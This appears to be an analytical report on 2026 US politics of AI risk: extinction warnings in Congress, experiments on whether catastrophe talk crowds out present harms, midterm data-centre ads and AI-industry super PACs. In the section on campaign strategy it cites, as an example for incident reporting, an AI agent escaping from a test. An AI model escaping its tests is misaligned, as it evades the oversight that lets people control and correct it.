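Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate commerce committee in September. On 2 December he declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. Only the president can formally declare one, and no vote followed (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). The speech was still one of the most direct statements about extinction by any US senator. Sanders said experts warned that AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He also spoke about jobs, privacy, children and democracy. He plans to bring the bill back in January.

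House members from both parties had started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her version comes closer to the concern about losing control of AI than most other proposals, but her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes.

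Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide which AI bills get hearings in 2027. They will have 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 Senate votes, including at least 11 Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come sooner than laws. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

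California acted faster, enacting two laws in the weeks before the Senate talks stalled, according to IAPP. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a kill switch, which was part of the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

On AI safety, the Senate negotiators had a problem to address and some political support, but no agreed policy. In a separate dispute over chip exports, Congress had all three by 1 December, although it had not yet voted on the final text. In November a scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had drawn attention to its sales to China. Lawmakers already had several bills restricting chip exports, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions, and the annual defence bill offered a way to pass them. Lau and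 colleagues describe a bipartisan push to do so before the end of the year.

It is too early to tell whether attention will fade as Downs expected. Campaigners are trying to sustain it. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement. That movement won over much of the public and the House but did not achieve a freeze.

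### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Crowding out occurs when one concern displaces another because attention is limited. Critics accused AI researchers of it as soon as extinction became a public topic. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of an earlier critique of language models responded to the pause letter. They said it overlooked the harm that AI companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, focusing on imagined future systems drew attention away from the people responsible for present ones.

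Müller and Spielkamp develop the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. They accept that long-term risks matter but object to the longtermist method of calculation, which gives future generations so much weight that they outweigh almost any present harm. They also think extinction is a convenient subject for companies, because research on superintelligence lets a company look responsible without threatening its business, whereas rules on discrimination or energy use would cost it money now.

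Müller and Spielkamp's point about the method is sound, though Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention doesn't use that method. The claim about displacement needs different evidence. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy spent $336 million on AI safety research, but this shows displacement only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A donor concerned mainly with extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

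The convenience argument has also weakened since 2023. Sanders wants to ban the product that the leading companies are trying to build, and a ban would damage their business far more than an audit for bias.

People worried about extinction make the reverse complaint, that nearer harms take up all the time politicians have for AI, and some evidence supports them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for AI legislation that, as AP describes it, covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but no catastrophic risks. In November, while Sanders's ban sat in committee, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that deals partly with the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But these priorities may only reflect what legislators care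 about, and they don't show that anybody would have worked on extinction if the electricity problem had not existed.

Some policies address both nearer harms and larger-scale risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination, dangerous models and synthetic DNA. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI used in hiring and lending and has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm.

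### Experiments on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and some about its benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much different risks worried them.

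Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The study had enough participants that it would probably have detected a large drop in concern about present harms.

This is good evidence against one version of the claim, in which each new fear pushes an old one out of people's minds. But the experiments were short. Reading a few headlines and filling in a questionnaire is different from seeing newspaper stories about superintelligence every day for a year and no longer seeing any about faulty welfare algorithms. The distraction that Gebru and Müller and Spielkamp describe would also happen largely through editors, funders and officials, who decide what the public can read about and what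 receives money.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which worries would make people demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public involvement in AI risk, and another of the group works for a campaign agency.

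They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They conclude that campaigners should talk about work, relationships and children, and use the resulting demand for regulation to reduce the severe risks as well.

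The two papers are compatible, because talk of extinction may leave people's other worries intact and still be a poor way to get them to act. The message test measured how people responded to messages, not whether they later wrote to a politician or changed their vote. It also came before the events of 2026, when a warning about extinction did gain the attention of senators. Coxon did not need to mobilise the public for that, because he worked at a leading company and the summer's incidents had made his fears easier to believe.

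The larger risk in the strategy is that demand for action on children and chatbots may produce a law that deals only with that problem, much as worry about fallout produced a test ban that did not limit nuclear arsenals. Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking for measures that both protect children and address extinction risk. Compulsory incident reporting, for example, would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that escapes from a test, while age checks would do nothing about the escaped agent.

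### What surveys cannot show about legislators' time

A survey participant can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a committee that spends a day on one has a day less for the other unless it finds more time for AI as a whole. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then decides to give a quarter of its AI hearings to extinction. If it still held four, present harms would get three. It would have to hold at least a third more AI hearings to avoid cutting those on present harms. With six in total, present harms would get four and a half, more than before.

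So the effect depends on how fast the total grows, which surveys of the public cannot measure. In the legislatures that Stanford tracks, mentions of AI grew by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024. Extinction could therefore have gone from no mentions in 2023 to up to 17% of the 2024 total without reducing the number of mentions of other AI topics. Its share was probably much smaller, since politicians seem to raise it rarely. On this rough evidence, extinction has not crowded out present harms in legislatures, though mentions are a poor measure of the hours committees spend on each topic.

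Better evidence would come from a study that sorted committee calendars, staff assignments and bill texts by type of harm and compared them over several years. No such study seems to exist for AI. It would also have to count the subjects other than AI that lost time to it. Most legislative time goes to those subjects, so an extra hearing on AI is more likely to replace one on something like college sports than one on biased algorithms.

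Congress could also make more time. In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI with its own members and hearings. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in the House are lobbying against a similar idea there to protect their own committees' control over the subject.

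## What election campaigns say about these risks, and what industry money pays for

Candidates can raise any issue they think will win votes, without needing committee time. Before 2026, few thought talking about AI or engineered pathogens would help them win, and no major-party nominee for US president made human extinction from either a campaign theme. AI became a large issue in the November 2026 congressional midterms, but the ads were mostly about electricity, water and the power of big companies.

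### Campaigns before 2026

Hillary Clinton was more worried about AI during her 2016 campaign than voters could tell. In her memoir *What Happened*, she wrote that every campaign trip to Silicon Valley left her more alarmed, and that her staff feared she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" in an Iowa town hall. On biological threats, she proposed a standing fund for health emergencies in response to the Zika outbreak, a natural epidemic.

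Both nominees talked about nuclear war. In their first debate, Donald Trump called nuclear weapons the greatest problem in the world. A week before the vote, Hillary Clinton's campaign released an ad featuring the woman who, as a child, had counted petals in the "Daisy" ad. Their silence about newer technologies therefore didn't come from a general reluctance to mention the end of the world.

Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination in 2020, built his campaign on automation's threat to jobs and proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month in response. Covid-19 then dominated the general election. Donald Trump blamed a laboratory in Wuhan for the virus, and Joe Biden promised to restore a White House biodefence office that Trump's administration had dissolved. Neither candidate said much about the possibility that somebody might deliberately create a worse disease.

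In early 2024 Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", though he was talking mainly about faked videos. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. In the September debate, Kamala Harris said the United States should win the race with China on AI and quantum computing.

Four British parties made promises about AI in their manifestos for the July 2024 election, but none of those passages mentioned extinction or engineered pathogens. Labour, which won, promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Conservatives promised more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, the Liberal Democrats a regulatory framework for all sectors, and the Greens a precautionary approach to AI's harms. Labour's rules would still have covered the systems that worry researchers most, so its manifesto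 promised action on an extreme risk without naming it.

### What the 2026 ads were about

By 2026 candidates could campaign against a physical part of AI, the data centres that companies were building to run it. Many people didn't want one of these large halls of computers nearby.

Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) covers 20,751 political ads that mentioned data centres and ran between 1 January and 24 October. In January, 42% of the ads supported data centres and 31% criticised them. In October, only 3% were clearly in favour and 57% were critical. The number of ads was growing quickly, so the shift may have come from critics buying many more ads rather than supporters buying fewer.

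Pew analysed themes in the 13,956 ads that ran from 27 July onwards, on which advertisers spent almost $12 million. The role of large corporations in building data centres came up in 30% of the ads, energy use in 24%, environmental effects in 17% and water in 15%. Nearly half of the critical ads discussed corporate interests, roughly twice the share of supportive ads, which focused more on jobs. A language model sorted the ads, and its results matched those of trained human coders about 95% of the time on a test set of 300.

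Extinction wasn't one of Pew's categories. The sample also left out any ad that warned about AI without mentioning data centres, so the study can't show how rare such warnings were.

Democrats paid for most of the candidates' ads, but Republicans who raised the subject were about as critical. Fewer than 1% of candidates' ads supported data centres.

The subject got much less attention on television. The *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, counted $7.6 million of broadcast ads about data centres by late August. That was 0.25% of spending on ads it had tagged by issue, and data centres ranked 43rd of 78 issues. Almost a third of the money came from Sherrod Brown, a Democrat running for the Senate in Ohio. The messages were local and practical. Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, complained that data centres were driving up electricity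 rates. Tom Tiffany, a Republican running for governor of Wisconsin, accused his opponent of favouring data centres while lakes ran dry.

AdImpact's figures stop before the busiest weeks. Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that spending on data centre ads rose another 61% in September, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Pew's and AdImpact's sums together come to about $20 million, less than 0.2% of the $12.06 billion that Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* (2026) gives for political advertising in the whole 2025–26 cycle. The true share was higher, because neither count covers every medium or the whole campaign. It also varied a lot by place. In Wisconsin, data centre ads made up about 14% of all political spending on Facebook and Instagram from late July.

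Voters decided on some data centres directly. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures to restrict them in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The restrictions won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

Some campaigners think these votes were about AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent people's fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives this view some support, since voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed a data centre in their community.

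People's own explanations are more mundane. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the reasons people wrote down. The most common was environmental damage, at 28%, while 15% cited quality of life and 10% cited utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers. Anyone worried about extinction would probably be in that last group, along with people with many other complaints.

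### How much AI mattered to voters

The most widely quoted figure comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin break this down into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major". The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of rogue AI would give the same answer. It also let people name as many factors as they liked.

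Polls that asked different questions that autumn got very different results:

- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.
- Just before the election, 42% said limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue, as *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports.
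- About 40% wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about 80% for the cost of living, in an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.
- In September 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% the previous December, as Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found for the progressive polling project Navigator.
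- Fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote, in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena that the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites.

A majority believed AI might threaten humanity, but almost nobody voted mainly on AI. Coleman and colleagues found the same gap between belief and priority in their surveys about extinction. The Navigator figure falls between these two results because people could choose several priorities, and 60% chose inflation and the cost of living.

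A rising fear of extinction is unlikely to explain AI's new importance in politics. The share who feared for humanity's future, 62%, was about the same as in August 2025, but the share naming AI as a priority more than doubled from December 2025 to September 2026. Opposition to a local data centre fits the timing much better, rising from 32% to 58% over the same period, although the polls can't prove that data centres were the cause.

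Navigator polled 3,000 midterm voters after the election. The cost of living motivated them most, and healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered, but *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) does not list AI among the main reasons. Voters in the same poll still preferred the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin (Navigator Research, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026).

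*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. Six months later Democrats and Republicans were attacking each other over data centres, partly because an issue that few voters rank first can still hurt an opponent in a close race.

### Candidates who mentioned extinction

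No one seems to have published a count of the ads, platforms or candidates that mentioned extinction, loss of control or superintelligence in 2026. Some politicians did raise these subjects, but the known examples don't show how many.

The clearest mention of extinction risk comes from Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election. "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction," he said in his victory speech, as quoted by NDTV Profit, after he had won and no longer needed votes. The sentence mainly attacks rich people who expect to escape a danger they created, so extinction fit a message that was already working. Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes candidates of both parties accusing each other of serving the AI industry.

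Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, offered more policy. She wanted outside experts or the government to review the most advanced models before release, which she said "starts to touch at some more of the existential questions". Most of her plan concerned jobs, including a tax on companies' use of AI to support welfare programmes. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* reports McMorrow's account of a minister at one of her events who called AI an "existential threat". The minister feared that machines would replace people, and had also asked about billionaires and stolen data. A count of the word "existential" would include the minister's remark, whether or not she was thinking of extinction.

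In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, published in The New Republic, a candidate for Congress describes planning to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, then hearing about it at every event in the first week. Voters raised existential risk more and more often. One watermelon grower complained about the cost of fertiliser and diesel, then said of "rogue bots" that it "seems like they might just kill us all". But most of the questions were about children, scams, work and privacy. The candidate argues that people in the technology industry talk about AI mainly as a future catastrophe, while most Americans see it making their existing problems worse.

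Birnbaum and Allison report in *Data centres to deepfakes* that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia made AI central to his re-election campaign. Warner described AI as an ideal bogeyman because it raises fears of both job losses and robots "going to take over". A candidate can raise both fears without proposing anything to address a robot takeover.

A candidate who campaigned on the risk of losing control of AI would have had an audience. In an October poll reported in KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People may take "human control" to mean anything from a doctor checking a diagnosis to preventing an AI takeover, but few voters would object to a politician who promised it.

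Engineered pathogens are almost absent from the campaign record. None of the ad studies or polls above covers them separately, and none of the candidates quoted here mentioned them. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, came fairly close with a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear dangers. Some candidates had written state AI laws that cover biological weapons, but their supporters could back those laws without hearing about that part. Voters could see new data centres and candidates could promise to stop them, but biotechnology had no equivalent.

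### Two networks with opposite aims

Much of the money spent on AI in the midterms went through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs focused on AI policy.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. Its main named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter regulation, and its backers included Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave that side $20 million and undisclosed donors gave millions more. OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that the groups were independent of them.

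| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules, no separate state rules | Stricter safety rules |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Spending in the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's account of the results, and Public First supplied its own total.

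Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, spending it against a few politicians who want regulation, and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future had a separate committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A non-profit, Build American AI, could run issue ads without naming its donors.

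The main target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June. The two networks spent $23 million on the race, about a fifth of their combined total.

### Ads that leave out AI

Many of the ads these groups paid for did not mention AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of Leading the Future's first ads, which supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. It presented him as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to American investment in technology and competition with China. The Los Angeles Times quotes an ad that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies, and another that used a compliment from Trump to recommend Maloy to Republicans.

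The groups left out AI because they wanted to influence future legislators more than public opinion. A member of Congress who owes a victory to an AI super PAC may listen to its donors later, whatever the ads were about, and one who has watched a colleague lose may be careful about opposing them. The ads only have to win the seat, so the groups choose whatever works best with those voters. Mentioning AI would often have hurt Leading the Future's efforts, since 51% of Americans viewed AI unfavourably by September.

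The pro-regulation side didn't always advertise its position, even though it was popular. Public First backed Maloy in a Republican primary, where Trump's approval was probably more useful to a candidate than a promise to regulate AI. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk can therefore pay for a campaign in which voters hear nothing about it. Leaving it out is consistent with tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, which ranked existential risk as the weakest message for mobilising people.

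### What the spending caused

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races, compared with 59% for Public First's. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, most of whom would have won anyway, so the difference doesn't show that its money worked better. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

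Candidates backed by heavy outside spending did not always win. Bores lost although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. In a Montana primary, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. He blames the money, which may have contributed, but such a wide gap suggests he had other problems too. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million in South Carolina to save Republican senator Darline Graham's seat, but she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

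An experiment on political advertising gives another reason for doubt. In a study of nearly 37,000 Facebook users and nearly 26,000 Instagram users, researchers removed political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Yello Politics' *An ad blocker for political ads?* reports no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. But most participants saw ads mainly from the side they already supported, and the presidential candidates were already well known. Ads may have more effect in primaries between two little-known members of the same party, where the AI networks spent most of their money.

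Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

That fear may help to pass laws, but using money to block one is easier. Opponents of a federal bill need to stop it only once, in either chamber or with a presidential veto. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 senators.

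The attack on Bores may also have discouraged other politicians from writing AI laws, an effect that wouldn't show up in election results. But after Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, also both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

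### Lobbying between elections

Wiener had already fought the industry over SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Unlike most campaign material, the bill dealt directly with both AI and engineered pathogens.

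OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and regulate a matter that should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while other well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, opposed it.

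Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even when people used them for harmless tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Lobbying may have influenced him, but he also heard these objections from people with no company to protect. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry's opposition weakened the law, but it still addresses catastrophic risk.

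The companies' larger aim was federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. Large technology companies wanted a single national approach, but Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump pursued part of the same aim by executive order. Reyner (2025), in *Fabrizio Poll*, reports that Trump said he would withhold broadband funds from states whose AI laws his administration judged to be holding the industry back.

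Federal pre-emption of state AI laws matters for extreme risks because states have passed the main American laws that require AI developers to address catastrophic harm. If Congress replaced these laws with similar or stronger federal duties, companies would no longer have to follow dozens of different rules. If it cancelled them without a replacement, that would leave voluntary promises such as the White House accord.

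Both sides have polls that seem to show the public agrees with them. Fabrizio Ward, polling for the advocacy group Building America's Future, found that 53% of voters preferred one national AI standard and 33% preferred separate state ones. Two weeks earlier, Demand Progress, on the other side, reported that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democrat who voted to stop states regulating AI, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The results are compatible because voters in the first poll could choose a federal standard, while the question in the second was about taking away state laws and didn't mention a replacement.

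### Whether companies bury the subject or promote it

Some critics accuse the AI industry of using its money to keep extinction out of politics. The candidate in The New Republic calls money the most obvious explanation for the lack of a serious national strategy, and points to what happened to Bores. Other critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies spread fear of extinction so that governments will write rules only the largest firms can afford. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), an opinion article, accuses industry leaders of fanning a moral panic about their own product and suggests that Elon Musk wants to hold back competitors.

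Some companies have spent money against laws on catastrophic risk, as the fights over SB 1047 and Bores show. There is much less evidence that they have silenced talk of extinction. Their own leaders raise it more openly than most candidates do. Democrats who attacked the industry still focused mainly on electricity bills and water. Presidential candidates were also silent about extinction in 2016 and 2020, before any AI super PAC existed.

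The second accusation has some basis too. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the Senate in 2023 that the government license powerful AI models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, and its president helped fund a network that wanted lighter rules. SB 1047 exempted developers of cheaper models, so the largest companies would have borne most of the cost. They might still have gained if the threshold discouraged smaller rivals from growing past it.

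Fear of AI was also widespread earlier than Townhall suggests. The article cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI could "destroy humanity" and describes this as a major change since December, but its evidence from December is a question about data centres. Reuters/Ipsos repeated a question about humanity's future over a longer period and found almost no change. If company leaders were trying to frighten the public in 2026, they had little effect on the answers to that question.

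The industry is also too divided for either accusation to apply to all of it. Anthropic's money supported candidates who wanted regulation, and OpenAI's president paid to defeat one of them. Commercial interest may shape both positions. A company that already spends heavily on safety loses less from rules that make its rivals do the same, and this could be true even if its leaders believe their warnings.

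Industry money explains why laws are weak better than it explains why politicians rarely discuss extinction risk. Companies spend most when a particular bill threatens them, and by then politicians are already discussing the problem. Industry money explains even less about why politicians rarely discuss the risks of biotechnology. No super PAC comparable to the two AI networks seems to have campaigned against rules for synthetic DNA in 2026, yet candidates mentioned engineered pathogens even less often than extinction from AI.
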